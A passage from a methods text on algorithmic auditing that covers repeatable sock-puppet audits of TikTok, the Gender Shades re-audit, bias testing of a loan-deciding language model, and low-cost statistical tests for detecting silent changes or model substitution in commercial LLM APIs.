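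These methods don't protect against a flaw in the design. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the results against Black applicants by 0.32. They then noticed that the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. Held-out queries with the same mismatch would have confirmed the false result.

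Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities to check that their method could find real ones. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. An auditor who finds nothing with such a method can rule out large effects but not small ones.

If a pattern passes these checks, the auditor can turn it into a predicate and start a new audit. For the flight site, the predicate might be that a partner's flight never appears above a rival's direct flight that is at least €10 cheaper, takes no longer, and leaves within half an hour of it. The auditor fixes the routes, dates and number of searches in advance, as in any predicate audit. Any violation is then observed directly in the site's results, so the finding doesn't depend on the surrogate.

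Testing the contagion theory of shadow bans would require an experiment. An auditor could create new accounts that post the same material, then randomly assign half to reply to banned users and half to reply to similar users who aren't banned. A clear difference in ban rates between the two halves would be evidence that the interaction itself matters, because random assignment rules out systematic differences between them beforehand.

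## Making an audit repeatable when users, content and algorithms change

An experiment on shadow bans would record what a particular set of new accounts could see on one platform over a few weeks. By the time another team tried to confirm the result, the users, their posts and the algorithm would all have changed. Whether the audit is repeatable then depends on what that team tries to repeat.

### Reanalysis, rerun and replication

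In a reanalysis, someone repeats the original analysis on the saved answers and should get exactly the same result. In a rerun, someone sends the same queries with the same code and should get a compatible result. In a replication, a new team varies the set-up and should reach the same conclusion.

| | What stays the same | What changes | Likely causes of a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Answers and analysis | The person and the computer | Missing data, undocumented steps or a coding error |
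| Rerun | Queries and code | The answers | Chance, an unrecorded setting, or a change in the system or its content |
| Replication | The question | Accounts, inputs, location or metric | A conclusion that depended on the first team's choices |

An audit can pass one of these checks and fail another. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study of names, the mismatched applications would have produced the same false effect in every reanalysis and probably in every rerun. Only a team that built its own applications would have been likely to get a different result.

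Two audit results are compatible if chance could easily explain the difference between them. Suppose the first audit of the lender measured a gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, and a rerun measures 6 points with the same standard error. The standard error of the 6-point difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9. A difference of 1.2 standard errors can easily arise by chance, so the results are compatible. Yet the first 95% confidence interval excludes zero and the second includes it, so anyone who compared only whether each result was statistically significant would report a failed rerun. Compatibility is also a weak test when the margins are this wide, because a rerun that measured 3 points would also have been compatible.

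### Twin accounts and the noise between them

An auditor can't run the same test twice on a platform that adapts to its users, because an account's first visit affects what it sees on the second. Sock-puppet audits address this by comparing accounts. The auditor creates two accounts with the same age, language, location and device, and scripts them to do the same things at the same time, except for one action. If one account likes cat videos and the other only watches them, the likes may explain why their feeds differ.

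*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), a study of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo with data from 2012 and 2013, lists several reasons why identical searches can return different results. Search engines keep updating their indexes, their data centres hold slightly different copies, and the companies test changes on some of their users. Results also depend on the searcher's IP address, which reveals a computer's rough location, and on the previous search. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the shop in Hawaii. This carry-over effect disappeared after about ten minutes.

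The researchers removed as much of this noise as they could. All accounts sent each query at the same moment, from neighbouring network addresses to the same address at the search company, then waited 11 minutes before the next one. A run of 120 queries therefore included 22 hours of waiting. The researchers couldn't switch off the companies' own tests, so they included a control account with the same settings and history as another account. They measured the remaining noise by comparing the results from these two accounts.

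Such settings need checking again in each new audit. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) repeated the carry-over test from Cambridge. After a search for train tickets to Manchester, a search for pizza places included a result about Manchester. Ten minutes later, that result no longer appeared. The researchers found no such effect in Google's news tab, so they could skip pauses there that would have been impractical with so many queries.

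To measure an effect against the noise, let D be the share of posts in one account's feed that its twin doesn't see. Then

effect = D(active account, passive twin) − D(passive account, passive twin).

One pair of each kind isn't enough, because the noise itself varies. Suppose the auditor runs five identical pairs, and five pairs in which one account likes certain posts, with these (invented) results:

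| | Posts that differ within each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | 66%, 69%, 70%, 72%, 73% | 70% |
| Pairs in which one account likes posts | 71%, 76%, 78%, 80%, 85% | 78% |

The estimated effect is 8 points. An auditor who had run only the last identical pair and the first active pair would have measured −2. If liking had no effect, the labels "identical" and "active" would be arbitrary. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten pairs into two sets of five, only six give averages at least 8 points apart in either direction, so the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance would be 6/252, or 2.4%. Each pair counts once in this test, however many posts it yields, because all the posts in a feed depend on the same account history.

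### What the first TikTok audits found

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, applied the twin design to TikTok's "For You" feed, a stream of short videos that the platform chooses for each user. They collected data between June and August 2021. In a typical run, two bots scrolled through about 90 posts on the TikTok website. One bot liked certain posts, watched them for longer or followed their creators, and the other only scrolled. Boeker and Urman completed 39 scenarios of about 20 runs each, and in 11 of the scenarios both bots only scrolled.

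On average, 66% to 70% of posts differed between these identical bots. Without the control scenarios, an auditor could have mistaken all of this difference for personalisation. In most of the other scenarios, the feeds diverged further. Following a creator had the strongest influence. Watching and liking had almost equal influence, and the paper's abstract lists them in the opposite order from its results.

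Another team would have struggled to guess some steps in the analysis. The differences between feeds dropped sharply around the ends of weeks. Boeker and Urman presumed that TikTok was updating its software and adjusted the data to remove the drops. If the drops had another cause, the adjusted trends could be wrong. They also warned that their findings might hold only for "a small time window", since TikTok keeps changing its algorithm.

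*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combined bots with viewing records that real users donated. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds watched 93% of the average video, compared with 84% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. This fits the idea that watching drives personalisation, but people may also watch more of a video because the feed suits them, so auditors use bots to test the effect of one action.

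### The 2025 replication

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat both studies. They took one of their metrics from a third study, which examined TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. They spent about nine person-months on the work over five months, and collected the data in January and February 2025, three and a half years after Boeker and Urman collected theirs.

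Each bot had a new account with a random name and date of birth. It logged in through the website four times, about a day apart, and went through 250 videos per session, watching each for at most two minutes. Every scenario used one active account and one control. There were 17 scenarios:

| What differed between the twins | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Country (Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine instead of the US) | 4 |
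| Watching some videos for longer | 7 |
| Liking videos | 3 |
| Following 5 or 10 creators per session | 2 |

The team ran four of the scenarios twice, bringing the total to about 42 accounts. The repeats showed no significant differences, so the results were repeatable over a short period.

#### What had broken

Boeker and Urman had published their code, but it lacked essential parts such as the description of the database, which Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct. The second study's link to its code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video in certain scenarios, and sometimes the text and the code disagreed. The earlier teams also hadn't released the videos TikTok had recommended to their bots, so nobody could redo the original calculations.

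TikTok had changed as well. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four an advertisement, which the old scripts weren't built to handle. The web pages' structure differed between countries and changed several times during the study. One of the interests in the 2021 audit was that summer's European football championship, which the feed was unlikely to show in 2025, so the team had to choose new topics.

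The platform also banned five of the bot accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards, nearly half the total. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to abandon the audit there. A likely reason was the proxy servers, which make a computer appear to be in another country. Some of them weren't in the country the seller had stated.

#### Watching against following

Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching was now the strongest signal, ahead of following. Liking had an effect only when the bots liked videos on chosen topics. Watching part of a video had little effect, watching it twice had slightly more, and watching it four times had a strong effect. The earlier studies had found that watching more than 75% of a video added little.

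Part of this disagreement may come from a flaw in the earlier designs. In some scenarios, the bots had watched the videos of interest for a shorter time than the rest, which could signal dislike. Boeker and Urman's results on watch time were already hard to interpret. When a bot watched selected videos for 25% of their length, its feed moved away from its twin's faster than when a bot watched for 75%. But the 75% bot's feed became more uniform more quickly, judged by hashtags, the topic labels that users attach to videos.

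Some earlier findings roughly held. Location still had a strong influence, and about 36% of videos matched topics the bots had watched or liked. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* had reported a personalised share of 30% to 50%.

#### How the metric changed the result

The ranking of watching above following depends on how one measures personalisation. One metric is the popularity of the recommended videos, which should fall as TikTok moves from general hits to videos for narrower tastes. The table shows how far the average number of plays fell between the first and last 125 videos:

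| Active account's behaviour | Fall for the control | Fall for the active account |
|---|---|---|
| Likes or follows at random | 18% | 67% |
| Likes videos on chosen topics or by chosen creators | 66% | 64% |
| Watches random videos for longer | 38% | 2% |
| Watches videos on chosen topics for longer | 64% | 70% |

The popularity figures can't support any ranking of the actions, even though by this measure random likes and follows have a large effect and watching random videos for longer seems to make the feed less personal. The controls in the first two rows had the same instructions, to watch every video and do nothing else, but their falls differ by 48 points, almost as much as the 49-point effect in the first row.

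Mosnar and colleagues relied more on hashtags. Their strict measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of distinct hashtags across both. If one video is tagged "cat", "funny" and "pets" and another "cat", "home" and "garden", they share one of five, or 20%. The lenient measure counts two videos as fully similar if they share any hashtag, or if any tag on one contains a tag on the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat".

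Under the lenient measure, the feeds of twins became 2.1 points less similar when one twin watched random videos for longer, and 1.4 points less similar when it watched chosen topics. They became 9.1 points more similar after random likes and 1.5 points more similar after follows. Following came second in the ranking only because the active accounts' own feeds changed over time. The evidence that watching influences the feed therefore consists of small shifts in one measure.

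For location, the strict measure gave similarities of 25% to 38% between accounts in the US and values about ten times lower for most comparisons involving other countries. The lenient measure gave 80% to 90% within the US and about 65% for the comparisons involving other countries. Both measures detect an influence of location, but feeds from different countries look almost unrelated under the strict measure and like variations on the same content under the lenient one.

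Comparing two studies can also mislead when they use different metrics. Mosnar and colleagues found an average similarity of 10% between identical accounts, compared it with Boeker and Urman's 35%, and inferred that recommendations had become much more diverse. The comparison can't show whether TikTok changed, because the 35% is the share of posts that two accounts had in common, while the 10% is an average similarity over all pairs of videos from the two feeds. If two accounts saw the same 100 videos on 100 unrelated topics, the share in common would be 100% and the average similarity 1%.

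#### What the bots' own data revealed

After the audit, the team used the GDPR right of access to ask TikTok for the data it held on the bots. The viewing histories matched the scripts almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

The bots had pressed the buttons, but TikTok's recommender may never have received the signal. If so, the audit compared watching with doing nothing, and its main finding is weak evidence of how much following matters for people who use the app. In 2021, TikTok did show Boeker and Urman's bots more posts from creators whose posts they had liked, so likes on the website probably counted then.

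Even with working buttons, the two studies would differ in both the platform and the method:

| | TikTok in 2021 | TikTok in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Method of 2021 | Following strongest | Not run |
| Method of 2025 | Can't be run | Watching strongest |

Comparing cells in the same row would show whether TikTok had changed, and comparing cells in the same column would show what the method contributed. Saved feeds from 2021 would have filled part of the gap, because Mosnar and colleagues could have applied their own metrics to them. They have released their code and data, so a later team can apply its own metrics to the 2025 feeds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) has since run sock puppets in TikTok's mobile app, which avoids the website's missing likes but adds another change of method.

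Bots that like content and follow accounts also leave traces on the platform, such as higher like counts. Bandy treats audits that affect the real system as a separate type, the "carrier puppet". Mosnar and colleagues undid every action they could after the study.

### Gender Shades and its re-audit

An auditor who controls the inputs completely can rerun an audit to measure whether the provider has improved its system. The best-known case began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, in April and May 2017. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's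 skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared error rates for four groups by gender and skin type.

All three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Photographs from the African parliaments varied more in quality, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African photographs separately, because they were consistent in quality and included people of all skin types. Among these, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody from the other groups.

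The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them in public in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the companies' new versions on the same photographs. The figures are historical and describe products from 2017 and 2018:

| Company | Errors, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
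|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

For the about 270 darker-skinned women in the set, IBM's errors fell from roughly 94 to 46 and Microsoft's from 56 to 4. The photographs were the same, so the drop must have come from changes to the services.

It is harder to establish whether the audit caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. These companies make a weak control group because nobody had tested their services on the photographs in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The announcements by IBM and Microsoft are better evidence, since both companies referred to the audit when they announced their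 updates.

The companies didn't have the photographs, but the first paper contained enough information to assemble a similar set. They could therefore have tuned their systems to faces like those in the photographs without improving as much on others. Testing this would require repeating the audit with new faces.

IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, though they left out faces that a service failed to detect. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who acts on every answer will experience the higher error rate.

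Le Merrer and colleagues suggest turning this kind of audit into a fixed predicate on a standard set of faces. A system would pass if its accuracy for each group exceeded 0.6 times its accuracy for everyone else. For darker-skinned women in 2017, the ratio was about 0.8 for Microsoft and 0.7 for Face++ and IBM, so all three would have passed. With a threshold of 0.8, Face++ and IBM would have failed in 2017 and passed in 2018, even though IBM's service still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six. A fixed predicate makes verdicts comparable over time but can hide the size of the problem, so the auditor should publish the error rates too.

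### A protocol for repeatable audits

These cases suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the predicate, the population, the metric and the rules for excluding data, and deposit the plan somewhere that records the date.
2. Run a small pilot with identical pairs to measure the noise. Use it to decide how many pairs or queries the audit needs, and keep the pilot's answers out of the final result.
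3. Send the queries from a script, with the versions under comparison running at the same time or in random order.
4. Check that the system registered each action, for example by requesting the accounts' data.
5. Produce every reported number from the raw answers with one script, and ask a colleague to run it on another computer.
6. Repeat the audit on fixed dates with the same script, and log every change to it.

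The archive should let a stranger carry out a reanalysis and attempt a rerun:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every input, in the order sent | Nobody can tell whether one query affected the next |
| Raw answers, such as whole pages | Later teams can't apply a new metric to old data |
| Time of each query | A software update in the middle of the audit goes unnoticed |
| Measured location of each proxy server | A "German" account may have been elsewhere |
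| Versions of the model, app, browser and scripts | A change in the tools looks like a change in the system |
| All settings, including confidence thresholds | Two teams report 3.5% and 17.0% for the same product |
| Failures, bans and missing answers | The surviving data may not represent the original sample |

Publishing all of this makes the audit easier to check, but it also shows the provider which queries to prepare for. The auditor can release the code and old answers but keep the next round's inputs private.

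### Auditing a language model whose answers vary

Suppose the lender replaces its classifier with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". The model picks its words partly at random, so the same application may get different answers on different calls. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so the auditor should test the model at the temperature the lender uses.

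This randomness makes the simple paired test unreliable. If the model approves an application 80% of the time whatever the applicant's name, two calls with different names will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and an auditor could mistake each disagreement for an effect of the name.

The remedy is the same as for sock puppets, a control pair that differs in nothing. The auditor sends each application twice under name A and twice under name B. If the approval probabilities are p_A and p_B and the calls are independent, then on average

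disagreement between names − average disagreement within names = (p_A − p_B)².

The result is zero if the name has no effect on any application and positive otherwise, even if the effects cancel out overall. Suppose name B raises the approval probability from 60% to 80% for half of the applications and lowers it from 80% to 60% for the other half. The overall approval rates are equal, but two answers to the same application disagree 44% of the time when the names differ and an average of 40% of the time when the name is the same. The excess of 4 points is the square of the 20-point effect (0.2² = 0.04). With 1,000 applications, the standard error of this excess is at most about 1.4 points, so the auditor would probably detect it.

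However, repeated calls with the same application are a poor way to estimate an average. Suppose half the applications have a 90% chance of approval and the other half have a 30% chance. If the auditor sends 1,000 different applications once each, the standard error of the estimated approval rate is 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor sends 100 applications ten times each, the standard error is 3.2 points, because the result depends heavily on which applications the auditor drew. Two calls per version are enough to measure the noise, and the rest of the budget should go to new applications.

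Repetition matters more when the rule forbids something outright. If a prompt makes the model reveal another customer's data in 2% of calls, a second team that tries the prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. It would need 149 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the violation at least once. The first team should report how many calls it made and how many broke the rule, and save the complete answers.

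The auditor also has to decide beforehand how to treat answers that are neither a clear approval nor a clear refusal. Suppose the model approves 300 of 500 applicants in one group, with 5 unclear answers, and 270 of 500 in the other, with 35 unclear answers. If unclear answers count as refusals, the gap in approval rates is 6 percentage points. If the auditor drops them, the rates become 300/495 and 270/465, and the gap shrinks to about 2.5 points. With a limit of 5 points on the measured gap, the model fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

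A plan for this audit could read:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Predicate | Changing the name changes the approval rate by no more than 5 points |
| Inputs | 1,000 applications, each sent twice under both names (4,000 calls) |
| Order | Random, with a new conversation for every call |
| Model | The lender's current version, with the identifier that comes back with each answer |
| Settings | The lender's instructions, temperature, length limit and tools, saved with every call |
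| Unclear answers | Count as refusals, and also report the result without them |
| Verdict | A violation if the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond 5 points in either direction |
| Reruns | Monthly, with 500 of the original applications and 500 new ones |

The margin of error would be about 3 points if the name affects most applications similarly. A measured difference of 9 points would then show a violation, and one of 6 points would be inconclusive.

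An outside auditor who can't see the lender's settings should record them as unknown. The auditor should also check that repeated calls are independent, because a provider may store an answer and reuse it to save computing time. Identical text in every repeat would be a warning sign if the setting normally produces variation.

The monthly reruns mix old and new applications. With the old ones, the auditor can compare results directly with earlier months and test statistically whether the model has changed. The new ones show whether an improvement extends beyond inputs that the lender may have seen. If the lender announces a new model, the auditor should run the full audit on both versions while both are available, to compare them using the same method, which the TikTok studies couldn't do.

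## Detecting whether the audited model has changed

Each monthly rerun in the lender's plan takes 4,000 calls, and if the lender changes its model just after one rerun, the auditor won't know until the next. An audit result describes the model that answered the queries, so it stops applying when the provider changes that model, often without an announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, also in 2025, affected 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. An auditor who could check often, with few calls, whether the model is still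 the same would know when to repeat the full audit.

### Testing "same" against "changed"

A change test compares new answers with reference answers that the auditor saved at the time of the audit. The null hypothesis is that the same model produced both sets, and the alternative is that the model has changed. Three numbers describe how good the test is:

- The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed.
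- The miss rate is the chance of no alarm when the model has changed. The test's power is 1 minus this rate.
- The cost per check matters more than in a single audit, because the auditor repeats the check indefinitely.

Frequent checks need a very low false-alarm rate, because an hourly test with a 1% rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC, the probability that a test of a changed model gives a higher score than a test of an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

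If the target algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input, a single different answer to a repeated input proves that the algorithm has changed. But the auditor has to find an input on which the old and new versions disagree. Random queries can miss rare disagreements, so auditors do better by choosing inputs on which different models are likely to disagree.

### Fingerprints of classifiers

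A fingerprint is a set of queries and answers that helps to tell whether a remote model is the same as a known one. Most research on fingerprints for classifiers has a different purpose, which is to help a company prove that a competitor has stolen its model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, divide these schemes into three parts, abbreviated to QuRD:

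1. Choose the queries. The simplest method draws ordinary inputs at random. Adversarial sampling alters inputs slightly to push them across the boundary between two answers. Negative sampling uses inputs that the known model gets wrong, and subsampling creates many variants of a few inputs.
2. Represent the answers. A scheme can keep the raw labels or scores, compare the answers within chosen pairs of inputs, or compare every answer with every other.
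3. Decide. The scheme either measures the distance between the two sets of answers or trains a classifier to judge them. Both approaches need examples from unrelated models to set the threshold.

For the lender, adversarial sampling would produce applications close to the cut-off. If the lender refused an applicant with an income of €2,499 at the time of the audit but approved the same applicant at €2,500, resending these two applications would reveal any change in that applicant's income threshold, but not a new rule about age.

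Godinot and colleagues also propose a much simpler scheme, the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH). The name refers to Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but unhappy ones differ. Similarly, good models agree on most correct answers but tend to make different mistakes. The owner therefore sends the suspect model an input that the owner's model misclassifies, and suspects theft if it gives the same wrong answer.

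Suppose the known model is right on a share a of inputs, the remote model on a share b, and they disagree on a share δ. On the known model's mistakes, they then disagree with probability at least

(δ − (1 − b))/(1 − a).

If both models are 95% accurate and disagree on 8% of inputs, they must disagree on at least (0.08 − 0.05)/0.05 = 60% of the known model's mistakes. Five random queries would then reveal a difference 34% of the time, while five of the known model's mistakes would reveal one at least about 99% of the time. This guarantee disappears for small changes, since the bound is negative if the models disagree on only 1% of inputs. The auditor also has to know the true answers to find the mistakes, which is easy for photographs of flowers but not for loan applicants.

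#### What the simple baseline revealed

Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with published schemes on two benchmarks of image classifiers, ModelReuse and SACBench. The table shows the share of stolen models that each method caught with 100 queries, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. IPGuard and SAC are two of the published schemes:

| How the thief made the copy | Random queries | IPGuard | SAC | AKH |
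|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it exactly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copied it and trained it further | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copied it and removed some weights | 71% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Trained a new model on its scores | 46% | 64% | 81% | 78% |
| Trained a new model on its labels | 7% | 12% | 59% | 46% |
| As above, with adversarial training | 6% | 2% | 100% | 92% |

AKH matched or beat most of the published schemes, though SAC did better on the hardest tasks. These results reflect the benchmarks more than AKH's quality, because the benchmarks' "innocent" models were too easy to tell from the stolen ones, particularly in SACBench, which SAC's developers built. Even random queries caught every exact copy and every copy with further training, so those tasks can't show which method is better. Godinot and colleagues also recombined parts of existing schemes into about 100 new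 ones. Starting IPGuard's search from misclassified images raised its detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

An auditor can't simply adopt the best scheme from this table, because theft detection and change detection have partly opposite aims. A thief may alter a stolen model to disguise it, so a theft test should ignore the small modifications that a change test should detect. Godinot and colleagues describe tampering detection, which checks whether a platform still serves the model its owner supplied, as a closely related problem. Evaluating change tests requires a benchmark of small changes.

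### Comparing a language model's answers

Language models' answers to the same prompt vary from call to call, so one different answer is not evidence that the model has changed. The auditor has to compare distributions of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with the text alone. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then computes

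distance = similarity within the old answers + similarity within the new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new,

where each similarity is an average over pairs. Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new ones at 14, and an old and a new one at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor shuffles the old and new labels many times and recalculates the distance. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks in their text, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

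Log-probability tracking needs more access but far less text. Before picking a token, the model gives each candidate a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and record these values. They repeat this several times because the values vary slightly with the server's hardware and the other requests it is processing. They then average each token's log-probability in the earlier and later samples, take the mean absolute difference across tokens, and again use shuffling to judge whether that difference is larger than chance would explain.

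To measure sensitivity, they built TinyChange, a benchmark that modifies open models by amounts ranging from tiny to drastic, using methods that include training them further, removing weights and adding random noise. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training, and across 290 modified models it had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878 but cost even more than Model Equality Testing.

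The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, only 164 of the 710 model endpoints that responded returned them. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) A provider can also stop offering log-probabilities or make them expensive to obtain. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

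Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, keeps the one-token answers but doesn't need log-probabilities:

| Method | Access needed | Queries per check | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 prompts, 10 answers each, up to 50 tokens | 16 cents |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 prompt, 10 answers of one token | 0.016 cents |
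| B3IT | Text, with temperature set to zero | 5 prompts, 3 answers of one token each | 0.025 cents |

The costs are based on the token counts and prices in the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They exclude the cost of collecting the reference answers, which the auditor does only once.

### How border inputs reveal small changes

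A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's first choice. Suppose only tokens A and B have a realistic chance, and let g be the model's internal score for A minus its score for B. At temperature T, the model picks A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

If the scores are tied, g = 0 and the probability is 50% at any temperature. Now suppose a slight update to the model raises g to 0.01:

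| Temperature | Chance of A before the update | Chance of A after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 1, an auditor would need roughly 300,000 queries to have an 80% chance of noticing the update. At a temperature near zero, the update shifts the answers from an even mix to almost always A. With an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature makes the update harder to detect. If A already leads by 2, the model picks A virtually every time at low temperature, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for tied prompts grows without limit for almost any small change in the model, while the ratio for all other prompts falls to zero.

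Border inputs are common enough to find by trial and error, because computers round the scores, which can create exact ties, and because small variations in the calculation can change the outcome of a near-tie from one request to the next. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, since the scores are real numbers.

#### An example with three repeated queries

The auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and looks for any that give different answers:

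| Prompt | Three answers | Border input? |
|---|---|---|
| "q" | The, The, The | No sign of it |
| "%" | I, It, I | Yes |
| "ü" | Sure, Sure, Sure | No sign of it |

A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times with probability 2 × (½)³ = 25%, so this search finds three quarters of such prompts. Trying each prompt only twice would find half. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three tries is the most efficient number unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs, though it is only slightly better than two.

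The auditor then sends "%" another 50 times as a reference and gets "I" 26 times and "It" 24 times. A month later, three more queries return "It, It, It". An unchanged model would also give three identical answers about 25% of the time, so three queries of one border input are not enough to tell whether the model has changed.

With five border inputs, the auditor could raise an alarm if at least four of them each give the same answer all three times. If all five are still evenly tied and the answers are independent, the probability of an alarm is 16/1,024, or 1.6%. If the model has changed and all five ties have broken, an alarm is practically certain. Chauvin and colleagues use a more flexible score. For each prompt, they calculate how far the shares of the answers have moved from the reference, then average over the prompts.

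#### Results on TinyChange

On TinyChange, this time with nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to use temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training. Log-probability tracking remained slightly better where available.

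The researchers used the second token instead of the first for one model, OLMo 2, because it began its answer to every prompt with the same token.

#### Results on live services

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With up to 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 95 endpoints (73%). With 2,000 prompts, the number rose to 99, and to 102 when they included models that must produce some reasoning before they answer. They found the full set of five on only 91 endpoints.

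The search failed on the other 29 endpoints. Two of these, both on Amazon Bedrock, hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see its first token. The rest showed no ties. DeepSeek's own service for its V3.2 model had no border inputs, but several other companies' services for the same model had dozens. Border inputs therefore depend on how a company runs the model as well as on the model. The sample left out free and expensive endpoints, so the success rate may differ for more expensive models.

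In an earlier trial, the researchers searched 93 endpoints, found border inputs on 53 and checked these daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Two others may be related to another replacement it announced around the same time. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the remaining alarms were correct or how many changes the method missed.

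Log-probability tracking has the same problem. Researchers used it to monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They asked four providers about earlier alarms. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Nebius, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

### Checking whether a service supplies the model it names

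A change test compares a service with its own past, so it can't detect a model that was wrong from the start. In model substitution, a provider supplies a different or cheaper model than the one it names. An auditor who suspects this needs to compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the named model, such as published weights or the developer's official service.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models against Meta's published weights, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

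In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and another three differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, while the resold versions were right about 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues stress that a mismatch gives reason to suspect substitution but doesn't prove which model answered or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

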